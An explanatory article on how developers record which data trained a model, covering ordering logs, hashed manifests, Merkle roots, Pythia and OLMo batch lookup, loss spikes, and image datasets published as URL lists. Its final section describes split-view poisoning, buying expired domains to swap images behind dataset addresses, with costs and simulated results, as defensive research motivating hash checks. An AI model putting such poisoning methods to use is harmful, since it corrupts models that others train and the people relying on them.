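# Records of which data a model was trained on, and when: ordering logs and hashed dataset manifests

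## What a record of training data contains

A record of training data is one or more files that show which data a developer used to train a machine-learning model, and when in training they used it. Such records come in two main forms, and a developer may keep both. An ordering log lists the documents in each batch and the training step at which the batch was used. A hashed manifest identifies the documents by cryptographic fingerprint, so that people can check them later even if the developer cannot keep or show the text.

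The need for records comes from how training works. A language model is a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. At each step, software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of steps the text has shaped the weights, but in general nobody can recover the text from them. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a proposal from Germany's federal office for information security, starts from the premise that the finished network supports no reliable conclusion about what happened during training, so the evidence has to come from the developer's records.

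### From document to batch

A document is one item as collected, such as a web page, code file or scientific paper. Developers gather documents from several sources, remove duplicates and text they judge to be low-quality, and choose a data mixture, which is the share of each source and how often it repeats. The open-source project Marin published the mixture it used for most of its 32-billion-parameter model's training: about 97% from a corpus built on web pages, 2.3% code and 0.5% mathematics.

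A tokenizer then turns each document into a sequence of integers (tokens), each standing for a word or part of a word, and the software usually adds a separator token at the end. Models train on windows of fixed length, but documents vary in length. The simplest method in *Datasets and Data loading*, the guide to the Allen Institute for AI's training library OLMo-core, is to join all the documents end to end and cut the result at regular intervals. *Optimizing Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, describes joining and shuffling of this kind as common practice. The cuts ignore where documents begin and end, so a long document can spread over many windows, and one window can hold a dozen short documents. OLMo-core also offers a packing method that keeps documents whole where they fit, a padding method that never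 mixes two documents in one window, and a method that interleaves pieces of several documents. Each method makes different windows from the same text, so a log of windows is useless unless the method is also recorded.

A document can be listed in the manifest without ever reaching the model, because the training software discards some text. According to OLMo-core's *data.numpy_dataset*, the software ignores any tokens left over at the end of a file whose length is not a multiple of the window length. The loader in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* also drops the last windows of an epoch (one pass through the data) if they do not fill a batch.

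Training software may shuffle files, documents, windows, or several of these in turn. In *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), one random generator picks the source of the next document, a second sets the order of the files (shards) within each source, and a third sets the order of documents within each file. The software then cuts consecutive windows of 4,097 tokens from the resulting stream. NVIDIA's Megatron Core library shuffles the documents, cuts windows, and then shuffles the windows.

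Finally, the software divides each batch among the processors. In Open-1B, with *R* processors, window number *m* goes to processor *m* mod *R*. The division doesn't affect the log as long as the whole batch stays the same, but Donaghy and colleagues point out that in conventional loaders, changing the number of processors also changes the order of the batches. Levanter, the training framework behind Marin's models, is explicitly designed to produce identical batches on any number of machines.

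### A toy run

Take six documents, A to F, with 5, 3, 11, 5, 6 and 2 tokens, separators included. That makes 32 tokens. Let a window hold 8 tokens, and join the documents in alphabetical order. Window 0 contains A and B. Window 1 contains the first 8 tokens of C. Window 2 contains the last 3 tokens of C and all of D, and window 3 contains E and F. (The lengths are convenient. In a real run the cuts would often fall inside documents.) Suppose the shuffle puts the windows in the order 2, 0, 3, 1, and that two processors take one window each per step. The log of the run, with tokens counted from 0, is then:

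| Step | Processor | Window | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | C, tokens 8–10; D, tokens 0–4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A, tokens 0–4; B, tokens 0–2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | E, tokens 0–5; F, tokens 0–1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | C, tokens 0–7 |

Step 1 involves four documents and step 2 involves three, so there are seven entries for six documents. C appears in both steps, and the model trains on its ending before its beginning. A record therefore can't match C to a single step, or step 1 to a single document. Levanter's *Data Loader Design* describes the mapping from raw data to windows as generally many-to-many. A second epoch would add more entries for every document, with a different neighbor in the batch each time.

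Megatron Core stores the same information compactly in three arrays, which NVIDIA's *datasets package* describes. The document index gives the order of the documents, here 0 to 5 for A to F. The sample index gives the document and offset at which each window starts: (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 8), (4, 0), and a closing entry (5, 2). The shuffle index gives the order in which the run uses the windows, here 2, 0, 3, 1. Its first entry is 2, so the run's first window starts at entry 2 of the sample index, counting from 0. That entry is (2, 8), which is token 8 of document 2. The next entry is (4, 0), so the window stops just before document 4. It therefore contains the end of C and all of D, as in the table. Finding the steps that used C requires finding every window that includes part of C, then looking up each window's position in the shuffle index.

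### Four kinds of record

The smallest useful record is a seed, the code and a manifest. The seed is the number that fixes a pseudorandom shuffle. It is meant to let anyone with the same files and code reproduce the order. OLMo-core, for instance, computes its shuffle from the sum of the seed and the epoch number. NVIDIA's *Data Loading at Scale* explains that thousands of processors can each derive the same order from one shared seed without communicating.

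This kind of record is also the easiest to break. The shuffling code has to be the same version, so OLMo-core's programmers put a version number in the name of the saved order file, with a comment to raise it if the logic changes. The files have to be the same and in the same order, and the tokenizer has to match, since one extra token in document A would move every later cut. OLMo-core stores a fingerprint of the dataset with each checkpoint and stops with an error if it has changed when training resumes, because a mismatch "will probably result in a different data order". Donaghy and colleagues also note that one seed produces three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU when each uses its own standard generator.

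Marin's 32-billion-parameter run shows how much a training run can differ from its recipe. The developers began with 8,192 windows per batch, dropped to 7,680 at step 18,500 because they then had three groups of chips and needed a number divisible by three, and returned to 8,192 at step 21,010. At step 160,000 they started a final phase, found two faults in it, discarded it and ran steps 160,000 to 192,000 again. Each of those step numbers therefore refers to two different training steps, and only the later one contributed to the released model.

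One fault was the shuffle, which sent position *x* to (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*, where *N* is the number of items and *a* shares no factor with it. This takes little compute but can leave related data bunched together, so the developers used a better-mixing formula for the second attempt. On the toy run, the old formula with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 gives the order 1, 0, 3, 2, so the same four windows produce a different log. The other fault was a file of test questions in the mathematics data. The developers had already updated their code to drop that file, but the cluster still held a cached copy of the older dataset. Anyone who rebuilt the abandoned phase's data from the updated code would have got a clean dataset and missed the problem. An auditor usually wants to know which data the run actually used, and the code alone may not show that.

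An explicit list of window indices for each step records the order without depending on the shuffling code. For the toy run, the list is "step 1: 2, 0; step 2: 3, 1". OLMo-core and Megatron Core both routinely save such lists to disk, mainly so that every processor can read the same order. The indices are only positions, so interpreting them requires the tokenized files in their original order, the window length and the method of cutting. If the tokenized files are gone, someone has to rebuild them from the text with the original tokenizer, and even a slight difference shifts the windows. The manifest that MaxText, a Google training library, reads for OLMo data holds much of this context: a format version, the window length, the tokenizer, the list of files, totals of windows and tokens, and a fingerprint. MaxText rejects a manifest with the wrong format version.

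A third kind of record holds a content hash for every document or every batch. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the bytes, so it doesn't depend on file name or position. Someone with a copy of document C from any source can compute its hash and look for it on the list, even ten years later. The record must state exactly what was hashed, whether the page as downloaded, the cleaned text, or the tokens. If the tokens were hashed, the tokenizer must be kept too. A list of document hashes doesn't show when the model processed a document unless each hash is stored with the steps that used it. A batch hash fixes the content and order of a batch, but it can only be checked by someone who can reassemble the whole batch. Berghoff's proposal combines document hashes with an index list. It stores each training item's number with its hash, the item numbers used at each step, the seeds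 and settings, and the initial weights.

The fullest record is the data itself, saved in the order used for training. A reader doesn't need the shuffling code, seed or file order to use it, and needs the tokenizer only to read the tokens as text. This record also takes the most space and reveals all the training data, so most developers would not publish it.

### Hashes, Merkle roots, salts and commitments

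A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. The glossary entry *hash function* from NIST, the US standards agency, lists two properties of approved functions. They are one-way, meaning it is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, and collision-resistant, meaning it is infeasible to find two different inputs that produce the same output. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one letter or space in the input gives an unrelated hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Hashes can therefore identify exact copies but not near copies, such as the same news article with a different advertisement on the page.

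A Merkle root is a single hash that commits to a whole list. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give a precise definition for a public log of website certificates, and they note that the mechanism works for any binary data. Hash each entry, then hash the results together in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, until one value remains. (The definition puts a different byte in front of entries and of pairs, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.) For the toy documents, with H for the hash function:

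- AB = H(A's hash, B's hash), and likewise CD and EF
- ABCD = H(AB, CD)
- root = H(ABCD, EF)

Suppose the developer has published only the root and later wants to show that C was on the list. The developer hands over C and three hashes: D's hash, AB and EF. The checker hashes C, combines it with D's hash to get CD, combines AB with that to get ABCD, combines this with EF, and compares the result with the published root. The checker never sees the other five documents. The proof stays short as the list grows, at about 20 hashes for a million entries and 30 for a billion. A similar proof shows that a later list contains an earlier one unchanged, with new entries only at the end, which suits a log that grows step by step. Proving that a document is missing is harder, because the checker needs the full list of hashes unless the tree is sorted by hash.

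Plain hashes have a weakness: anyone can guess. If a document consists of a ten-digit telephone number, a computer can hash all ten billion possibilities and find the match. A salted hash guards against this. The developer joins a random string, the salt, to the document before hashing and keeps the salt secret, so that only people who receive it can test a guess. The price is that an author can no longer check the list for a novel without the developer's help. (Keyed hashes, which use one secret for the whole list, involve much the same trade.)

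A commitment is a published value that binds its author to data without revealing the data. A salted hash of the toy log is one example. The developer publishes the hash on the day the run ends and reveals the log and the salt a year later, so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Collision resistance stops the developer from producing a different log with the same hash, and the secret salt stops outsiders from guessing the log before it is revealed. Berghoff adds that the developer must sign the root so that nobody can swap it. Everyone must also see the same root, because Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people.

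A matching hash proves only that two sets of bytes are identical. It is not evidence that the developer had a right to the data or that the data is harmless. Berghoff states that hashing does not show that the data is free of manipulation, so a poisoned document (one planted to change the model's behavior) still gets a valid hash. A match also does not show that the model trained on the document, because a developer can hash a clean dataset, publish the root, and train on something else.

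### Why the same data can give different weights

The natural way to test a record is to run the training again and compare the weights. On ordinary hardware, the record does not quite determine the final weights, although Berghoff's procedure for complete verification, which ends with this check, assumes that it does. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of adding. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In another test, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

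Training consists largely of such sums. Each update adds up contributions from every token in the batch, and thousands of processor cores work on the parts at once. Some routines add each part as soon as its core finishes, so the order varies from run to run. PyTorch is a widely used training framework. According to its documentation, *Reproducibility* (2026), several standard routines for attention, a central operation in language models, do this by default in the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. Results can also differ between software releases and chip types, even with identical seeds.

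The first differences are in the last digits of a few weights, but they can grow because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), showed that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. A rerun that doesn't reproduce the original weights is therefore weak evidence against a log, at least when the rerun covers many steps on ordinary software. Developers can remove the problem by fixing the order of addition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports doing this in its own training with minimal overhead, and Donaghy and colleagues extended the idea across different makes of chip, with some loss of speed.

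## Pythia, OLMo and PaLM: finding the text behind a given training step

Looking up the text behind a training step requires the data files and the order in which they were used, but no training, so the rounding errors that spoil a rerun don't affect it. The standard example is Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI built to study how models change during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One set of eight was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model received the same data in the same order. At the time, no other public family combined this with open data, open checkpoints and such a range of sizes.

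Each Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 windows of 2,048 tokens, which is about 2.1 million tokens per batch and about 300 billion in total. That batch was four to eight times the usual size for models under a billion parameters, but Biderman and colleagues used it for every model so that the smallest would train on the same text as the largest at any given step. They saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps. If a model gains some ability between steps 64,000 and 65,000, a researcher can read the 1,024,000 windows it trained on in that interval.

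The Pile has 334 billion tokens under Pythia's tokenizer, but the runs stopped at 300 billion, so the standard models never trained on about a tenth of it. The copy without near-duplicates has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on that copy began a second epoch at around step 99,000. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge researchers to use the published data loader, not the dataset, to count the text a model trained on.

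### From step to window to document

EleutherAI's training library, GPT-NeoX, uses Megatron's data code, so the three arrays from the toy run also describe Pythia. The toy run kept its documents in alphabetical order. A real run shuffles them first, which gives the document index more to do. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, with windows of 1,024 tokens, the arrays contain these entries, with positions counted from 0:

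- shuffle index: 4, 0, 2, 6, …
- sample index, entries 4 and 5: (5, 300) and (6, 24)
- document index: 8, 8, 9, 6, 7, 5, 8, …

The shuffle index starts with 4, so the run's first window is window 4. It starts at (5, 300), meaning token 300 of whichever document is at position 5 of the document index. That is document 5, which has 1,300 tokens. The window ends at (6, 24), 24 tokens into the document at position 6, which is document 8. The model's first window is therefore the last 1,000 tokens of document 5 followed by the first 24 of document 8. (Document 8 keeps reappearing because the example shuffles three epochs together.)

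Finding the text behind a step starts with the positions of its windows in the shuffle index. If batches and windows are both numbered from 0, window *j* of batch *k* is at position 1,024*k* + *j*. Step 50,000 is batch 49,999, so its windows are at positions 51,198,976 to 51,199,999. The checkpoint named "step 1000" was trained on batches 0 to 999, so it's easy to be off by one.

Finally, the lookup has to turn a document number into text. *TokenSmith* (2025), which presents a tool for retrieving batches by step number, describes the two files used for this. The .bin file stores all the tokens in a single row, and the .idx file lists the length of each sequence and the byte at which it starts.

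*Pile Preshuffled Seeds*, the description of EleutherAI's published index files, gives their sizes for each seed as 842 MB for the document index, 1.3 GB for the sample index and 649 MB for the shuffle index. At four bytes per number, the files can cover about 210 million documents and 162 million windows, which is roughly the whole Pile. A run uses 146 million of those windows. EleutherAI made the files for PolyPythias, a set of 45 further runs in five model sizes, with nine new seeds for each size. The page for one of those models, *pythia-160m-seed1*, also lists models in which only the data order or only the initial weights differ from the original.

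The software shuffles documents before it cuts windows, so a new seed changes which documents share a window and where the cuts fall. *PolyPythias* (2025) therefore prefers the term "batch composition" to "data order", which is slightly inaccurate. Window 4 under one seed may not exist under another, so a window number identifies a piece of text only if the seed is recorded with it.

Most researchers can avoid the arrays because EleutherAI also published the windows already cut and in training order, so a window's position shows which step used it. Pietro Lesci, posting as pietrolesci, rearranged the version without near-duplicates into 143 files, one for each 1,000 steps, and gave every window a batch number. Anyone can query these files online without downloading them. Each window in them has 2,049 tokens, since the model reads the first 2,048 and predicts the last 2,048.

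### Gaps in the published order

Pythia's data order is about as well documented as any, but people still had trouble using it. In October 2023, GitHub user prakharg24 asked how to reproduce the exact batches (*Batch Viewer*, 2023), and other users were still adding questions a year later. One wanted only the part of the Pile that came from arXiv, the archive of scientific papers. Hailey Schoelkopf, one of Pythia's developers, replied that the tokenized data had not kept the labels showing which source each document came from. A researcher who looks up a batch therefore has to recognize the text or search the original Pile for it to identify its source.

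The other problem was the separator between documents. Schoelkopf wrote that the developers had put one end-of-document token between consecutive documents. Lesci had already noticed that a small sample of the windows contained none (pietrolesci, *Sequence "packing" logic*). He then checked a sample of 100,000 and again found none, contrary to the documentation. Nora Belrose, another EleutherAI researcher, found the same thing. Lesci later came to think that the Pythia runs had used no separators.

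The missing separators affect the lookup in two ways. The tokens don't show where one document stops and the next begins, so the lookup needs the file of document lengths. Also, anyone who rebuilt the data from text by following the documentation would add one extra token per document. After 2,048 documents, every cut would be off by a full window, and the collection has about 210 million documents.

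A published data order can also come from a different training run than the checkpoints. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), which measured how strongly Pythia models memorize text from particular batches, left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because of a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the data order. An index file would not reveal such a mismatch, because it would still return plausible text for every step.

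### OLMo: an order computed from a seed and a list of files

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) publishes the data, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models. The code repository for the second generation, *OLMo*, links to the settings for each run, compressed tables of the training data, and checkpoints saved at least every 1,000 steps. AI2's more recent releases use OLMo-core.

The main mixture of OLMo 3's training data has 950 files and 724 million windows of 8,192 tokens each, according to the code of MaxText, which can also train on it. Suppose a batch has 512 windows and someone wants to know what the model trained on at step 3,000 of the first epoch.

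1. Number the windows. Go through the files in the order of the list and cut each into windows, ignoring leftover tokens at the end. Window 0 is the start of the first file, and the numbering carries on from file to file. MaxText's documentation warns that the order of the list matters, because swapping two files would renumber the windows.
2. Shuffle the numbers, using the sum of seed and epoch. OLMo-core counts epochs from 1, so seed 42 gives 43 for the first epoch.
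3. Take the slice for the step. Step 3,000 uses positions 1,535,488 to 1,535,999 of the shuffled list.
4. Find the file. Say that one of those positions contains the number 396,500,000, and that the first 520 files have 396,200,000 windows between them. The window is then number 300,000 in file 521, and it starts at token 2,457,600,000 of that file.
5. Find the documents. The file is a bare row of tokens, but OLMo's data does have separators. Search back from the start of the window to the previous separator and forward from its end to the next, then turn the tokens into text.

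The arithmetic is simple, but an independent attempt is most likely to fail at step 2. According to its code, MaxText's shuffle mirrors OLMo-core's, but the same seed gives a different order because MaxText seeds its generator with a SHA-256 hash of the seed and epoch, while OLMo-core uses their sum.

The two libraries also divide the shuffled list differently. OLMo-core cuts it into batches and then shares each batch among the processors. MaxText first gives each host (a machine that loads data) its own stretch of the list. With the toy order 2, 0, 3, 1 and two windows per batch, OLMo-core always produces the batches (2, 0) and (3, 1). MaxText does the same with one host. With two hosts, the first gets 2 and 0 and the second gets 3 and 1, so the batches become (2, 3) and (0, 1). MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* describes each window as a function of the seed, the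 host's share and the step. A record for MaxText must therefore include the number of hosts, which a record for OLMo-core can leave out.

A saved copy of the shuffled list avoids these problems. The developers of a 13-billion-parameter English model in the BigScience project published the list that their software generated when training first started. Their note, *This data is from 13B-en training*, explains that others can replay the order through the data loader without doing any training.

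Outsiders can rebuild an OLMo training order if they have the right code and files. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this for the last stage of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens, about 1% of the model's training. The stage has 23,852 steps, each with 512 windows of 4,096 tokens. They needed the order to train a second copy of the model on the same sequence, with 24,081 of the 12,212,224 windows replaced. They compared every inserted window with a fixed manifest, checked a sample of the unchanged windows before training and before each restart, and had the order independently audited afterwards.

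### Which Wikipedia articles had a checkpoint seen?

A user who signed as Mario asked OLMo's developers whether one could find out, for a downloaded OLMo 3 checkpoint such as the one at step 3,000, exactly which Wikipedia articles the model had been trained on up to that point.

In principle, repeating the five steps above for every window of the first 3,000 batches answers the question. This is easier for OLMo than for Pythia because MaxText's index takes a label along with each file's path. If the Wikipedia articles are in their own files, the search can discard all other windows before reading any text. The remaining work is to decode the tokens, split them at the separators and match each piece to an article.

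Figures for the previous generation show how much text this would involve. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists 6.17 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, containing 3.7 billion of the mixture's 3.9 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model used 1,024 windows of 4,096 tokens per step. By step 3,000 it had processed about 12.6 billion tokens, of which some 12 million would be from Wikipedia and Wikibooks if the shuffle was even. At an average of 600 tokens per document, that makes around 20,000 articles, plus a few fragments of articles that were cut. The list is manageable, but producing it requires the shuffled order for the entire mixture and access to the right token files.

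The list would also omit any copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. Over 95% of OLMo 2's mixture came from the web, so the model may have been trained on an article's text without using the Wikipedia files. To rule that out, someone would have to search the text of every window up to the checkpoint.

Matching text to training steps is harder for a finished model. Walsh and colleagues trained the last stage of OLMo 2 7B three times from the same starting point, with a different data order each time, and averaged the weights. For the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models they averaged four runs. The final weights therefore have no single last step, and any account of their data has to list all the runs in the average. *OLMoE* (2024) describes an earlier AI2 model whose developers reshuffled the whole dataset before the final 100 billion tokens, so a seed for the first part of training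 wouldn't give the order of the second.

### Tracing loss spikes to text

Developers look up batches mostly when something goes wrong. The loss, the prediction error that training reduces, should fall slowly, but in large runs it sometimes jumps within a few steps. Such a spike can leave the model worse or ruin the run, and the obvious response is to read the text the model was processing at the time.

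According to *TokenSmith*, the OLMo 2 developers did this and found windows in which a short run of tokens repeated many times. Walsh and colleagues then removed such documents from the data. The rule, given in *OLMoE*, discards any document in which a span of 1 to 13 tokens repeats 32 or more times in a row. It would discard a page with a long line of identical symbols, or a table with the same four tokens in 40 successive cells.

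OLMo-core applies the same limit again to windows during training. MaxText copies the rule and by default sets the loss to zero for every token in an offending window, so the window contributes nothing to the update. MaxText keeps the window in the batch because removing it would upset the division of data among hosts. Several documents may share a window with one bad table, and the ordering log will list all of them at that step even though the model learned nothing from them there. A complete record therefore needs a list of the masked windows, or at least the exact filter, so that a reader can work out which windows were masked.

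*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two more cases. The developers traced two loss spikes at the very start of training to text with abnormally little variety, such as a single token filling a whole window. They also saw the loss dip 16 times in each phase of training, at regular intervals. The dips came from documents so long and repetitive that cutting them into windows of 8,192 tokens produced exact duplicates. The data had been sorted by hash, which puts identical windows next to each other, and then split into 16 similar parts, so the duplicates came up at about the same place in every part. The regular dips would have been hard to explain without knowing how the data was laid out. Removing the duplicates from the prepared data was difficult, and the developers left them in.

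### When the text is only part of the cause

The evidence suggests that not every loss spike comes from bad text, so filtering the data would not be enough to prevent them all. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that ignoring as few as 0.2% of tokens, the ones with the highest loss, eliminated the major spikes in a 162-million-parameter model. But it also made the model learn less well overall, and the tokens responsible showed no pattern that could be used for filtering. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and the state of the optimizer, the routine that turns errors into changes to the weights. The optimizer keeps running averages from earlier steps, so the same batch can be harmless at one point in training and disruptive at another.

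*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the most detailed case. It describes a family of open models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's training, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500, but that didn't fix the problem. Going back further, to step 196,000, did, and the second pass through the same stretch had no spike at that point. A little later the run restarted more than 40 times from step 200,500, and it moved on only after the developers went back to step 200,000.

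If those passes used the same batches, as the word *replay* in *K2-Horizon* suggests, the text can't have been the whole cause. The weights and the optimizer's averages must have differed slightly the second time, which rounding alone can cause. So a log that identifies the batch at a spike gives a developer a possible cause. To confirm it, the developer has to run the batch again from a different checkpoint, which requires a record good enough to rebuild the batch exactly.

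### Planned order and consumed order

Whatever causes a spike, developers have to keep the run going, and their usual remedies change which data the model uses. An early example is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google trained in 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), its developers saw roughly 20 spikes, and each time they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The developers of OPT, another large model of the period, lowered the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) before restarting. The Ling developers' software automatically detects a spike, cancels that update and puts the batch's data back at random into later batches.

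These remedies leave different traces. Take a run with planned batches 1, 2, 3 and so on, a checkpoint after step 5 and a spike at step 7:

| Response | Batches behind the weights after step 8 |
| --- | --- |
| No spike | 1 to 8 |
| Return to step 5 and repeat the data | 1 to 8, with steps 6 and 7 run twice |
| Return to step 5 and skip batches 6 and 7, as with PaLM | 1 to 5, then 8, 9 and 10 |
| Cancel the update and scatter its data, as with Ling | 1 to 6, then batches mixed with data from batch 7 |

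The seed gives the first row in every case. After a skip like PaLM's, that row is wrong for every later step, since step 8 uses batch 10 and each further skip adds to the gap. After 20 skips of unrecorded length, nobody could match a step to its text from the seed and code. Ling's method makes reconstruction harder still, because the later order depends on exactly when the software detected each spike and on a second random choice. Even repeating the same data leaves duplicate step numbers, as in Marin's run.

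Such interventions can be frequent. The *K2-Horizon* developers normally restarted from the latest checkpoint after a spike, but in 40 other cases they went back to an earlier one, 29 times in the first phase and 11 in the second. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps. Much of the instability occurred on branches they later abandoned, so it never affected the final model. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the series, also documents abandoned runs, comparing them with the successful one and counting the spikes that restarts had erased.

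Ordinary restarts can change the order as well. When OLMo-core loads a checkpoint, it divides the number of tokens used so far by the current batch size and rounds down to find the next batch. Suppose a run has used 80 windows in batches of 8 and restarts with batches of 6. Eighty divided by 6 is 13 and a bit, so the run resumes after 13 batches of 6, or 78 windows, and uses the last two windows again. (During a run, OLMo-core is stricter. It accepts only batch sizes that are a whole multiple or fraction of the old one, specifically to avoid losing or repeating data.)

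A log for such runs has to record what the model consumed. The training software should write each entry when it applies the update, not when the data loader fetches the batch, because loaders fetch batches ahead of time and a crash can leave some of them unused. Each entry needs the step, the branch of the run, the windows in the batch and any windows that a filter masked. Each restart needs an entry with the checkpoint it started from, so that a reader can trace the run backwards from the released weights and leave out the abandoned branches. Those branches are still worth keeping in the log, because they will contain most of the text suspected of causing a spike.

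## Conceptual Captions and LAION: publishing hashes instead of images

People can look up the text behind a Pythia or OLMo training step because the developers published the data. Publishers of large image datasets often can't publish the images, because other people own the copyright, some of the pictures are private, and the files would fill hundreds of terabytes. Instead, they publish a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each image, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original websites. Google's Conceptual Captions, from 2018, lists 3.3 million images. LAION-5B, released by the nonprofit LAION in 2022, lists more than 5.8 billion.

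The list fixes the addresses and the captions, but the owner of each website can replace or delete the image at any time. Two laboratories that download the images from the same list a year apart get different training data, so the name of the list and a seed aren't enough to reconstruct what either trained on.

Some datasets are still published as lists of web addresses. *Theia* (2026) describes software for collecting 100,000 images from one such list, Incidents1M, which covers photographs of disasters and accidents. The software replaced each dead address with another from a reserve of 1.7 million, so a second run would probably collect a different 100,000 images. It also checked that each file had arrived complete. This check catches broken downloads and error pages, but it would not detect a different image at the same address.

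### Buying the address of an image

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could exploit this cheaply. A website's owner leases its domain name (such as example.com) and loses it after failing to renew. Anyone can then buy the name and choose which file each old address returns. The captions stay the same, so the buyer can pair a new image with someone else's caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer saw one image and the user downloads another.

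At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION list. That is about 40,000 images, far more than an attack needs. The researchers simulated one on their own copy by replacing 1,000 images, or one in 400,000. The model trained on that copy then mislabeled the image they had targeted in 60% of cases. (Planted text can affect language models too, as the next section describes.)

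Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. About 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, were on expired domains, compared with 0.3% for the English part of LAION-5B. But even a new list is exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Their servers returned only error messages, so the experiment poisoned no data. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

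They found no sign that anyone had done so. Among Conceptual Captions domains with more than ten images, only one had both a new owner and visibly different pictures, and its owner was a domain reseller showing advertisements. LAION-400M was harder to check because the original files were gone and only numerical summaries of each image's content remained. Judging by those summaries, about 175 million of the 408 million images had changed within five months of the list's release. The researchers looked through a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious.

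### A hash beside every address

The defense is to turn the list into a hashed manifest. When compiling the list, the maintainer computes the SHA-256 hash of each image and publishes it beside the address and caption. The user's software later hashes whatever the address returns and discards the image if the hashes differ. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for LAION-5B take up less than 200 gigabytes. The images take up 240 terabytes even after being shrunk, according to the Python Package Index page for *img2dataset*, a popular download tool.

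Few of the ten datasets had suitable hashes before the study:

| Dataset | Released | Hashes before the study | Added afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig | 2010 | Yes, from version 1.2 | – |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | Yes | – |
| VGG Face | 2015 | No | None reported |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | No | SHA-256 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | No | SHA-256 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | No | SHA-256 |
| LAION-5B (three datasets) | 2022 | Only of the address and caption | SHA-256 |
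| COYO-700M | 2022 | Only a tolerant hash | None reported |

LAION-5B's original hashes could not reveal whether an image had changed, because they were computed only from the text of its URL and caption. Three more datasets came out in 2023, after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings, and none included hashes of the images.

Publishing hashes also doesn't help unless someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub had no official download tool, so people relied on third-party scripts. Only one of the six most popular scripts for each dataset could verify the hashes, and the one for PubFig required the user to run a separate step to do it.

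For the larger lists, about three quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged came from the download tool img2dataset. They added an option to the tool to verify SHA-256 hashes. The option is still off by default in version 1.47.0, and the PyPI page recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe". Even with the option off, the tool computes a SHA-256 hash of each downloaded image before shrinking it to 256 by 256 pixels, and saves the hash with the image's address. A user who skipped the check can do it later by comparing the saved hashes with the published ones. The saved hashes are also a better record of what a model trained on than the published ones, because they describe the images the user received.

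The comparison works only if both sides used the same hash function, and for LAION-5B that isn't certain. Carlini and colleagues report SHA-256 hashes, but LAION's own later account mentions MD5, an older function, and the example command on the img2dataset page also checks MD5. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack on image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 and warns that an attacker may easily pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. This probably overstates the danger. In the practical attacks on MD5, the attacker has to make both of the files that share a hash, so the attacks threaten images the attacker supplied but not a stranger's photograph.

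### Why most of the images no longer match

A more serious drawback of exact hashes is that strict checking can discard most of the images still available. Carlini and colleagues measured this on Conceptual Captions by comparing image files from a 2018 download with files fetched from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online.

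Nearly all of those changes were probably harmless, since the search for attacks in the same dataset had found so little. Websites shrink pictures to make pages load faster, crop them to fit a new layout, or replace them with sharper versions. Saving a JPEG again at a different quality setting changes most of its bytes, even if nobody can see the difference. The new file's SHA-256 hash is then unrelated to the old one, just as it would be if the picture showed something else.

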